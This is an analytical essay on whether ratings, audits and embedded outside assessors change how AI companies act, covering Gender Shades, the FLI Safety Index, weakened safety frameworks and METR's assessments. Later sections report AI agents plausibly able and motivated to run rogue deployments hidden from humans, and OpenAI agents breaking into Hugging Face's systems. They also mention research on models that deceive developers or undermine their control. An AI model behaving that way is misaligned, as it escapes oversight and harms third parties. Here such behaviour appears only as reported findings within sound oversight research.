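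Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their findings in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018. By the end of June 2018, all three had released new versions of their systems. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the Gender Shades test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades | Error on all faces, 2017 | Error on all faces, 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
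|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | – | 6.6% | – | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | – | 8.7% | – | 31.4% |

The named companies improved most on darker-skinned women, the group on which they had performed worst, with error rates falling by 18 to 30 percentage points. Their error rates on lighter-skinned men fell by at most 0.3 points because they were already close to zero. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men in 2018, but their results for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

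The study's main weakness is that Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 results for Amazon and Kairos, shown as dashes in the table, so they couldn't compare improvements. Those two companies might have improved just as much as the companies named in the first audit, but from a worse start. The comparison does show that the problem had not disappeared across the industry by August 2018.

The companies were not chosen at random either. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police forces were using its software, and Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the original audit. The audit had therefore already had some influence on Kairos, which was not one of its targets, and this would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was. With only three companies targeted by the original audit and two that were not, anything unusual about a single company strongly affects the comparison.

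Even so, the audit very probably sped up the repairs. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the improvement, because an unchanged program should give much the same answers to the same photographs. Raji and Buolamwini also suggest that naming several competitors at once increased the pressure, since each had to worry that the others would fix the problem first.

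The value of the repairs is harder to judge. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17%. The companies did not have the original set of photographs, but the published paper gave enough detail that they could have assembled it and tuned their products to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested a related task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

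Improving the measured result also did some harm elsewhere, as one would expect from the multitask problem. To make its training data more diverse, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had not consented to this use.

### How far the changes reached

The repaired classifiers don't fit neatly into the four levels of effect. The companies changed their products, which goes beyond disclosure and written policy, but the study contains no evidence that anyone delayed or cancelled a release. The repair also made the software more accurate overall, which was commercially attractive, so it required far less outside pressure than holding back a profitable model would.

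The evidence that audits and transparency scores change safety staff, budgets or authority is only suggestive. Microsoft created a committee on AI ethics in March 2018, shortly after Gender Shades came out, but Raji and Buolamwini do not show that the audit caused this or that the committee could stop a product. Bommasani and colleagues expect the index to strengthen employees who favour openness by giving them concrete targets to cite, but they don't document a case of this happening.

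The 2025 index covers companies' internal organisation more directly, with indicators for the organisation chart of the teams behind a model and for how the developer divides computing power among them. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed the chart. But a company can earn both points by describing its existing arrangements, so the score doesn't show whether safety staff gained money or authority. Neither the index nor the repeat audit tracked safety budgets or release decisions over time.

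Some of the companies later made decisions at level 4. In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell such software to the police until Congress had regulated it. Microsoft has since announced that it is retiring the gender classifier it had repaired, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. By 2020, campaigners and legislators had cited the audit in letters to Amazon and to federal agencies. But the June 2020 decisions came two years after the audit, during the mass protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, so the audit's influence on them is impossible to separate from that of the protests.

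## Safety grades and the companies' written safety frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to judge whether a company's safety rules are any good, which transparency scores don't measure. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since December 2024 and graded six companies in all of them. Four of the six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) now score higher than in the first edition, but the same four have weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

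### How the institute makes a grade

In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator is whether experts with no ties to the company could test a model before its release. The institute's staff gathered evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies, and sorted it into grading sheets. Seven outside experts read the sheets for the domains they knew best and gave each company a letter grade for each domain. They decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

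The institute turns the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Every domain has the same weight, so the four indicators for safety frameworks count as much together as the ten for information sharing. Anthropic, which came first, received these grades:

| Domain | Indicators | Grade | Value of the letter |
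|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2.7 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 3.0 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | 3.3 |

The six values add up to 15.3, an average of 2.55, but the published score is 2.66. The institute probably calculates the overall score from unrounded domain averages and rounds each one down to a letter only for display. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, printed both the averages and the letters. It listed Anthropic's 2.67 for risk assessment as a C+, even though 2.67 is just short of the 2.7 for a B-. If the 2026 letters were rounded down in the same way, Anthropic's true average could be anywhere from 2.55 to just under 2.90, a range that includes 2.66.

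Rounding down affects the headlines. The institute stresses that no company scored above a C+, but Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between December 2025 and July 2026 because its score fell from 2.31 to 2.28. (The text of the July report still lists it as a C+.) If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade by one step (0.3), its overall score falls by 0.3 ÷ 5 ÷ 6 = 0.01. Three such changes would have been enough to lower OpenAI's grade to a C. Two reviewers also left the panel after the previous edition, and one joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagree.

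### Scores and survey answers over four editions

In this table of overall scores, a dagger marks each company that answered the institute's survey.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67† | 2.66† |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10† | 2.31† | 2.28† |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08† | 2.01† |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32† |
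| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11† | 0.62† | 1.12† | 0.88† |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75† | 1.23† | 1.17† | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |

The six companies graded in all four editions averaged 1.25 in the first, 1.57 in the second, 1.74 in the third and 1.63 in the fourth. Most of the rise came in the second edition, when the institute replaced its original 42 indicators with 33 and the panel also changed. For the fourth, it kept all 35 indicators from the third and added two, and the three leading companies' scores barely changed.

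DeepSeek's scores show that the measure can be unstable. The company had no safety framework of its own in any edition, yet its score nearly tripled in five months and then fell by more than half. In the third edition, the Future of Life Institute noted that reviewers had commended Chinese companies for practices that Chinese law requires. Some of the rise may therefore reflect how reviewers judged Chinese law.

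Survey participation is a simpler sign of whether companies care about the index. Two of six companies answered at first, then three of seven, five of eight and five of nine. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced for the institute that five leading companies had taken part for the first time. But three of those five had answered before, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

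The trend suggests that most leading developers would rather cooperate than be seen to refuse, but answering takes little effort. The institute cut the survey from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition. It also counts participation towards companies' grades. In 2024 it lowered a company's transparency grade by one step for not engaging, and survey participation has since been a separate indicator. In December 2025 it advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba to complete the survey, and only Meta did so. Meta had also changed its leadership in the meantime, and reviewers noticed that it then took the risks of advanced AI more seriously. xAI stopped answering after having done so three times.

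Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, makes the stronger claim that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. If so, this would be rare evidence of a rating reaching the people who make safety decisions. But Tegmark leads the organisation that does the rating, named no company or decision, and cited the rise in participation as support. No published source corroborates the claim. Even if it is true, it might not mean much, because a company has to discuss the survey internally just to decide who fills it in.

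### A rater with a cause

The institute also campaigns for AI regulation and began a multimillion-dollar effort in February 2026. Its projects include a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and how it engages with proposed safety laws, so a company can lose marks partly for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Axios points out that several of the reviewers are also prominent advocates who worry about advanced AI.

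Mistral, the French company that came last, objected that the index penalises open models. It publishes its model weights so that businesses can adapt the models and build in whatever safety controls they need. It argues that outsiders can scrutinise open models, and that a few closed companies are deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

The objection has some basis. One indicator is whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, and preventing this is very hard once anyone can download the weights. For this reason, reviewers in the first edition criticised Meta for releasing its weights. But openness explains only part of Mistral's grade. The company signed the Seoul commitments but still has no safety framework, it did not answer the survey, and its models did badly on safety benchmarks. A company can publish both its weights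 and a framework, as Meta has done.

The institute's advocacy gives it a motive to grade harshly and to exaggerate its influence, but readers can check much of its work because the grading sheets are public and link to their sources. The facts in the sheets, such as who can overrule a safety committee, are more dependable than the letter grades.

### The retreat from pausing

The leading companies have loosened the most demanding promise in their safety frameworks, the promise to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of the frameworks and quotes the clauses that changed.

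Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety procedures fell behind its models. In October 2024 Anthropic softened this to a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it lacked the safeguards a model required. It still promised to pause training certain models if its security was inadequate, but it replaced that promise too in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic will delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

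The other three companies loosened their frameworks in different ways. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. Among other conditions, it must disclose the adjustment publicly, and the overall risk of severe harm must not rise. Its framework still calls for halting development at the highest threshold. In September 2025 Google DeepMind allowed itself to consider, when deciding whether to deploy a model, how much risk the model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

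In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than these labels suggest, because the old version already required staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, and the new one forbids outside release without strong evidence that the protections withstand attack.

Anthropic defended its revision as a move to "more realistic unilateral commitments". This defense has some merit, because a modest promise that a company keeps protects people better than a strict one that it abandons under pressure. Anthropic also requires its board and its independent trust to explicitly approve any decision to go ahead in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. But a pause that depends on what competitors do gives little protection when several companies are closely matched, which is when the temptation to cut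 corners is greatest.

The institute's reviewers were dismayed, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the first edition after the change. Meta's rose from D+ to C-, OpenAI's stayed at C+, and Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for detailed definitions, risk tiers and outside review. A company can evidently loosen its most demanding promise and still earn a better grade for its framework if the rest of the document improves.

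Four editions of grading were not enough to protect the promise that the institute cared about most. The grades may still have had some effect, because the companies might have weakened their frameworks even more without them.

### Counting what changed

Individual clauses can mislead, so Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tried to count every substantive change. Zhu collected all the public versions he or she could find of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven developers had revised theirs, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions. The comparison tracked commitments, meaning sentences in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it in the next version, or moved it to another document. Zhu also recorded new commitments.

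A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. For example, changing "will" to "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not. Finally, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change and its direction.

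Of 710 commitments, old and new, the companies materially changed 306 existing ones. They weakened, removed or moved elsewhere 230 of these (75%). If the 173 commitments they added also count as changes, that share falls to 48%. Zhu classed changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, but excluding them lowers the 75% only to 70%.

The frameworks have therefore grown longer while many of their older promises have loosened. The count doesn't measure whether the frameworks are weaker overall, because losing a commitment to pause counts the same as losing one item from a list.

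The eight revisions that came with an account of what had changed contained 392 material changes. The companies clearly announced 140 of these, alluded to 134 without giving the substance or direction, and did not mention the other 118 (30%). The study's main figure, that 64% of material changes were not clearly announced, combines the last two groups.

Both figures exclude xAI, which made 88 material changes over four revisions without publishing any account of them. Counting those changes as unannounced would raise the 64% to 71%. The figures also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu checked one of these revisions in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes.

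Companies announced most of their well-known retreats from safety commitments, including the changes that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic made to their rules on pausing and release in 2025 and 2026. However, Anthropic did not mention that it had softened its rules in October 2024. Other changes were easier to miss. For example, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", but in 2025 it kept only a clause that allows outside evaluation at its discretion, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this change.

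The companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu takes this as a sign of decoupling, in which a company displays what outsiders like and says less about the rest. The evidence for that is modest, because the gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as announcements. By that measure, the companies failed to announce 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They mentioned most of their weakenings, but often too vaguely for a reader to know what had been weakened.

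### How far to trust the count

Zhu relied heavily on AI models to classify the changes. A Claude model did the first pass, Zhu checked about a third of its rows individually, and Claude models then repeated the work several times. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies under study. There is no obvious sign of favouritism, since 93% of the traced changes in Anthropic's February 2026 revision were classified as weakenings.

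The models' codes agreed well on which changes were material and which way they went, but less well on whether a company had announced a change clearly or only vaguely. On that question, codes from two other Claude models had agreement scores of 0.59 and 0.60 with Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

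Some results changed more than others when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The share of weakenings fell only from 77% to 75%, and the share not clearly announced from 67% to 64%. But the share that companies never mentioned fell from 53% to 30%, so that figure depends a good deal on how strictly the coder reads a changelog. All the models used rules that Zhu wrote, and different rules might give different results.

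### What raters see in a framework

Unannounced changes to a framework matter for ratings because raters usually score one version at a time. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, developed the criteria that the Future of Life Institute uses to assess safety frameworks. They cover how a company identifies risks, turns them into measurable thresholds, reduces them and decides who is responsible. In the July 2025 edition of its ratings, the institute adopted SaferAI's assessment of the frameworks. By 2026 it was using SaferAI's indicators and evidence but leaving the grades to its reviewers.

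According to Zhu, the most detailed scoring of this kind is by Stelling and colleagues, who applied 65 criteria to twelve developers' frameworks in 2025. With that many criteria, a rater can check whether a threshold includes a number or whether the text names a person who can stop a launch. But the scores describe the text on the day of scoring. Stelling and colleagues listed changes for the two companies that revised their frameworks during the study, and observed that without changelogs outsiders can't tell adaptation from weakening. The study of the White House commitments has the same limit. It measured companies only once, so it can't show whether they were improving.

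xAI shows how a series of grades can miss what happens in between. In July 2025 the institute advised the company to strengthen its draft framework. xAI replaced the draft five weeks later, and in December the institute praised it for having formalised its framework. The grade for that domain stayed at D+. But by Zhu's count, 17 of the 27 existing commitments that xAI materially changed became weaker, including one on having outsiders test its safeguards. xAI replaced that framework in turn on 30 December 2025. The institute's grading sheets from June 2026 still listed the August version. The mistake probably made little difference, since the December text contained only nine material changes, but it shows how easily raters can lose track of a company that doesn't announce its revisions.

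Outside raters can also stop monitoring companies. AI Lab Watch, a website run by Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what leading developers were doing to prevent catastrophes, and the institute relied on its list of safety research. As of July 2026, the site had last been updated on 15 September 2025, and the institute had to add later research itself. A company that expects a rater to stop has less reason to make lasting changes to improve its score.

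### The law as a rival explanation

Two sets of rules now cover the documents that raters read. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, the protections they apply, and how they review both when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. Developers that make a material change to a framework must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

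The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to base decisions to develop and release models on whether the risks are acceptable, and to give the people responsible for managing those risks enough staff, money and computing power. They must assess their safety framework at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why they have changed it, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

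Some new documents appeared very close to these dates. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and xAI released its new version two days before the California law took effect. Of the 19 revisions in Zhu's collection, ten date from January to early July 2026 and nine from the more than two years before. But Anthropic made five of those ten, and most of the ten came months after the California deadline.

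The timing of the framework updates can't show whether the law or the ratings prompted them, because the institute published its third edition on 2 December 2025, just before the same deadline. The wording of the updates is more helpful. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a justification within thirty days of a material update, in nearly the same terms as the California law. xAI's June 2026 version adopts the European Code's language of acceptable "systemic risk". Microsoft states in its changelog that it adjusted how often it reviews its framework "to align with regulatory obligations". None of the company explanations that Zhu quotes mentions a grade.

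Following the law didn't always make a framework stricter. Microsoft had been reviewing its framework every six months but switched to at least every twelve, the minimum under the European Code. xAI had a rule that it would release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. In June 2026 it replaced this undemanding numerical limit with a general criterion of acceptable risk, although the institute had been asking companies for measurable thresholds. Google DeepMind had already removed a number from one of its thresholds in 2025. Meta, however, included test scores in its new thresholds for cyberattacks.

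A law that obliges companies to obey their own frameworks may encourage them to promise less, but Zhu's figures give little support to this as a general explanation. Weakenings made up 78% of the traced changes before the California law took effect and 72% afterwards. Companies could have loosened their promises in anticipation, but Anthropic's first softening, in October 2024, came well before the law passed. The law also did not visibly make revisions easier to follow. The share of changes that companies did not clearly announce was 60% before it and 67% after, though the difference means little with only three revisions before and five after.

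The most promising example of the index influencing companies also coincided with a government deadline. In December 2024 the institute gave Meta and xAI an F for safety frameworks because they had none. Both published one in February 2025. But companies had agreed at the Seoul summit to publish their frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris that same month. Five companies that the institute had not graded (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia) also published their first frameworks that month, while Zhipu AI, which had also received an F, published none. The Seoul promise is therefore a better explanation than the grades for why Meta and xAI published theirs.

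If the index protected commitments, the companies it grades should have weakened a smaller share of theirs than ungraded companies did. Among revisions made after the first edition, 74% of the traced changes at the five graded companies were weakenings, compared with 71% at Microsoft and Naver, a South Korean company, neither of which the institute grades. This rough comparison gives no sign that the grades made companies keep their commitments. However, two ungraded companies are too few to rule out a modest effect, and other groups, including SaferAI, have scored both.

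## Assessors with access inside AI companies

A rater who works from published documents can hold a company only to what it has chosen to write down. During 2026, several developers gave outsiders access to unreleased models, internal records or staff, so those outsiders could also affect decisions by telling managers something the managers didn't know. A public grade works by raising P, the reputational penalty in the inequality V + P > C. A private warning that a model is more dangerous than its makers believed raises V, the value they place on the harm avoided. But the company decides who gets access and what they see, and it usually has some control over what they publish.

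Developers had used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's practice as of November 2025. Outside groups tested early versions of a model before its launch, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and a few could read the model's raw reasoning. All the groups signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve anything they published. OpenAI offered to pay every group regardless of its findings, and some declined payment.

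The same post gives an unusually specific account of outside assessors changing a company's safety testing. Before releasing gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained the model to do harm to see how dangerous others could make it. It asked outside assessors to review its method over several weeks, changed the procedure in response, and published a record of which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. This is the company's own account, but an itemised record is better evidence than a general statement that feedback was useful.

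The gpt-oss reviewers changed how OpenAI measured a danger, which is different from changing what it released. OpenAI also writes that outside assessments have "shaped deployment decisions", but in none of its examples did an assessor's findings lead it to release a model later or in a different form.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whole companies, whereas most outside testing had covered a single model at launch. It assessed whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their internal models and answered questionnaires about how they used and supervised their agents. One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, testing the software that monitors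 its agents.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that in February and March 2026, agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR says its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

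Each company also received a private report with recommendations. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, mentions these reports in its announcement. The companies' responses to the recommendations would be the most direct evidence of whether the exercise changed anything, but no recommendation is publicly known to have led to a change at any of the four companies. METR's progress report, written in June, lists findings, media coverage and new hires, but no recommendation that a company had adopted.

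That silence is weak evidence either way. A company could have followed all the advice in its private report without any outsider learning of it, or it could have ignored the advice. METR could reduce this uncertainty in a later round by publishing how many of its recommendations each company had adopted, without revealing the recommendations themselves.

The terms of the exercise also affect how much readers can infer from it. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary that urges Congress to require assessments of this kind, praises the exercise for giving companies no right to approve the final report. But companies could withdraw without readers being told. If one had been alarmed by a draft and left, the report would have covered only the remaining companies, which might have looked safer than the whole group. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms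 readers would not have known if it had.

There is a reasonable case for the withdrawal clause. A company that fears an embarrassing report may otherwise refuse to take part, and then nobody tests its internal models. The clause lets the company take part and still avoid the embarrassment by withdrawing late. The public then learns nothing, but the company's managers have still heard whatever the assessors told them before it withdrew.

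Because access is voluntary, assessors also can't see inside companies that don't offer it. Since 2023, METR has listed fifteen evaluations of particular models or groups of models. It did twelve in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, and METR did them without the developers' involvement.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, investigate for six days. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

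Unlike the Frontier Risk Report, the investigation began after the harm had happened. The investigators' task was to establish what the agents had done and how they had reasoned, not whether OpenAI's managers had been careless. Six days is a short time even for that narrower task.

OpenAI reported that it had delayed training runs and made its alignment requirements stricter. The delays are decisions at level 4, the deepest of the four levels of effect. The new requirements are a change in policy, but they can also reach level 4 if a model fails to meet them. OpenAI said in a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

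The accident is enough to explain both measures. A company whose agents break into another company has to worry about lawsuits, customers, regulators and another break-in. OpenAI's own staff could also see that something had gone badly wrong. An investigator's report might have affected how long OpenAI delayed its training runs or what the new requirements said, but there is no public evidence that the investigators asked for either measure.

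Pressure for caution was also building before the outside report appeared. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's management was therefore hearing calls for restraint from some of its own senior people about a month before the investigators published anything.

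The investigators probably had more influence on what outsiders knew. People have reason to doubt a company's account of its own accident, and OpenAI could not easily dismiss findings by people it had let in. Their work also helped to inform Congress. On 30 September METR's president testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face incident and similar patterns across the industry, in a statement published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The hearing was about attacks by AI agents, so senators might well have held it without any outside investigation, but they would have had less information.

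### From pledges to a government accord

The accident also strengthened the argument for giving assessors access earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face incident arose well before outsiders usually test a model, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where agents run. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but its point about timing still holds.

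Anthropic was the first to promise embedded evaluators with the same access as an employee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman's promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. The investigators had published some of those details seventeen days before the promise, so the details may have contributed to it. Rivalry is at least as likely an explanation, since OpenAI would have looked evasive if it had refused what Anthropic had just offered.

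On 22 September, OpenAI began to define what it had promised by publishing four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessors publish it. Software companies commonly ask for the same thing, because a public description of an unfixed security hole helps attackers. A publication deadline can also speed up the repair. But the principle makes an assessor's influence harder to see, because the company can present a problem as solved by the time readers learn of it.

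On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. (The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026).

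The Accord goes further than a request for documents, because an internal safety team would be a change at level 3, which concerns staff, budgets and authority. How much it adds is unclear, since companies that already have safety teams could meet that commitment without hiring anyone, and neither deadline has arrived yet.

Altman made his pledge before the Accord, so the Accord can't explain why he made it, but it may have affected what OpenAI did about it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its later agreements with assessors as part of its commitments under the Accord and did not mention the pledge. The Accord's promise to hire an outside auditor is easier to keep than Altman's promise to treat outsiders like employees, so the Accord may have given OpenAI both a reason to make agreements with assessors and a lower standard to meet.

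### A disagreement over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's arrangement was the first to produce public results, and its terms changed considerably within weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an older agreement. They saw only the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers reworded some passages after hearing from the company but changed none of their conclusions.

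The embedded team that began work in October had much more to examine, and it had the right to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. Anthropic made extensive redactions, which it said were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning that relies on it. They have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with an ordinary research paper, particularly because METR and Anthropic's researchers both thought much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

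Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 assessed the danger that AI would automate AI research and so speed up the development of more powerful systems. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it went against the company on one point, finding it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

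This is close to what embedded assessment is supposed to achieve. A company that judges its own models and wants to keep going has a motive to decide that they haven't reached a threshold. Here an outsider with access to the private version of the report and much other internal data publicly disputed the company's judgement. The disagreement was mild, because "plausible" allows that Anthropic may have been right, and METR did not think the models were dangerous.

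The two METR reports appeared on 5 November. According to NPR, the one on the speed of research at Anthropic worried people in the field about how near the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and some called for new regulation. Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November. METR's findings were relevant to such a decision, but the timing alone doesn't show that they led to it, and campaigners were also pressing the company that month.

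### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and METR had worked with OpenAI before. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
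| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not announced | Findings as the work proceeds, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not announced | Not announced |
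| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model receives rewards for successful behaviour. METR has also reached a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring systems.)

The scope of each assignment is narrow, but assessors have some freedom within it. METR will set its own priorities within the training run, and can sample the model at different stages and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff may ask for more access during the work. OpenAI decides on each request, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves which Transluce employees take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality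 and conflicts of interest.

OpenAI may ask both groups to redact confidential information. In Apollo's case this includes the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups may tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes them as essential to the pilot. They improve on the 2025 contracts, under which publications needed OpenAI's written approval and even the terms of the agreement were confidential.

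The restriction on Transluce is harder to defend. Its team will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Public reports on these models would be the most informative, since the Hugging Face incident arose during development and METR's Frontier Risk Report was about agents inside companies. The unredacted findings do go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take complaints directly to that committee. Much of the pilot's effect may therefore depend on a few committee members whom outsiders can't observe.

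Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule makes sense because employees can be mistaken about work outside their own team. But it gives OpenAI a say over the claims that are hardest to prove any other way, such as a remark that managers overruled a safety researcher. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

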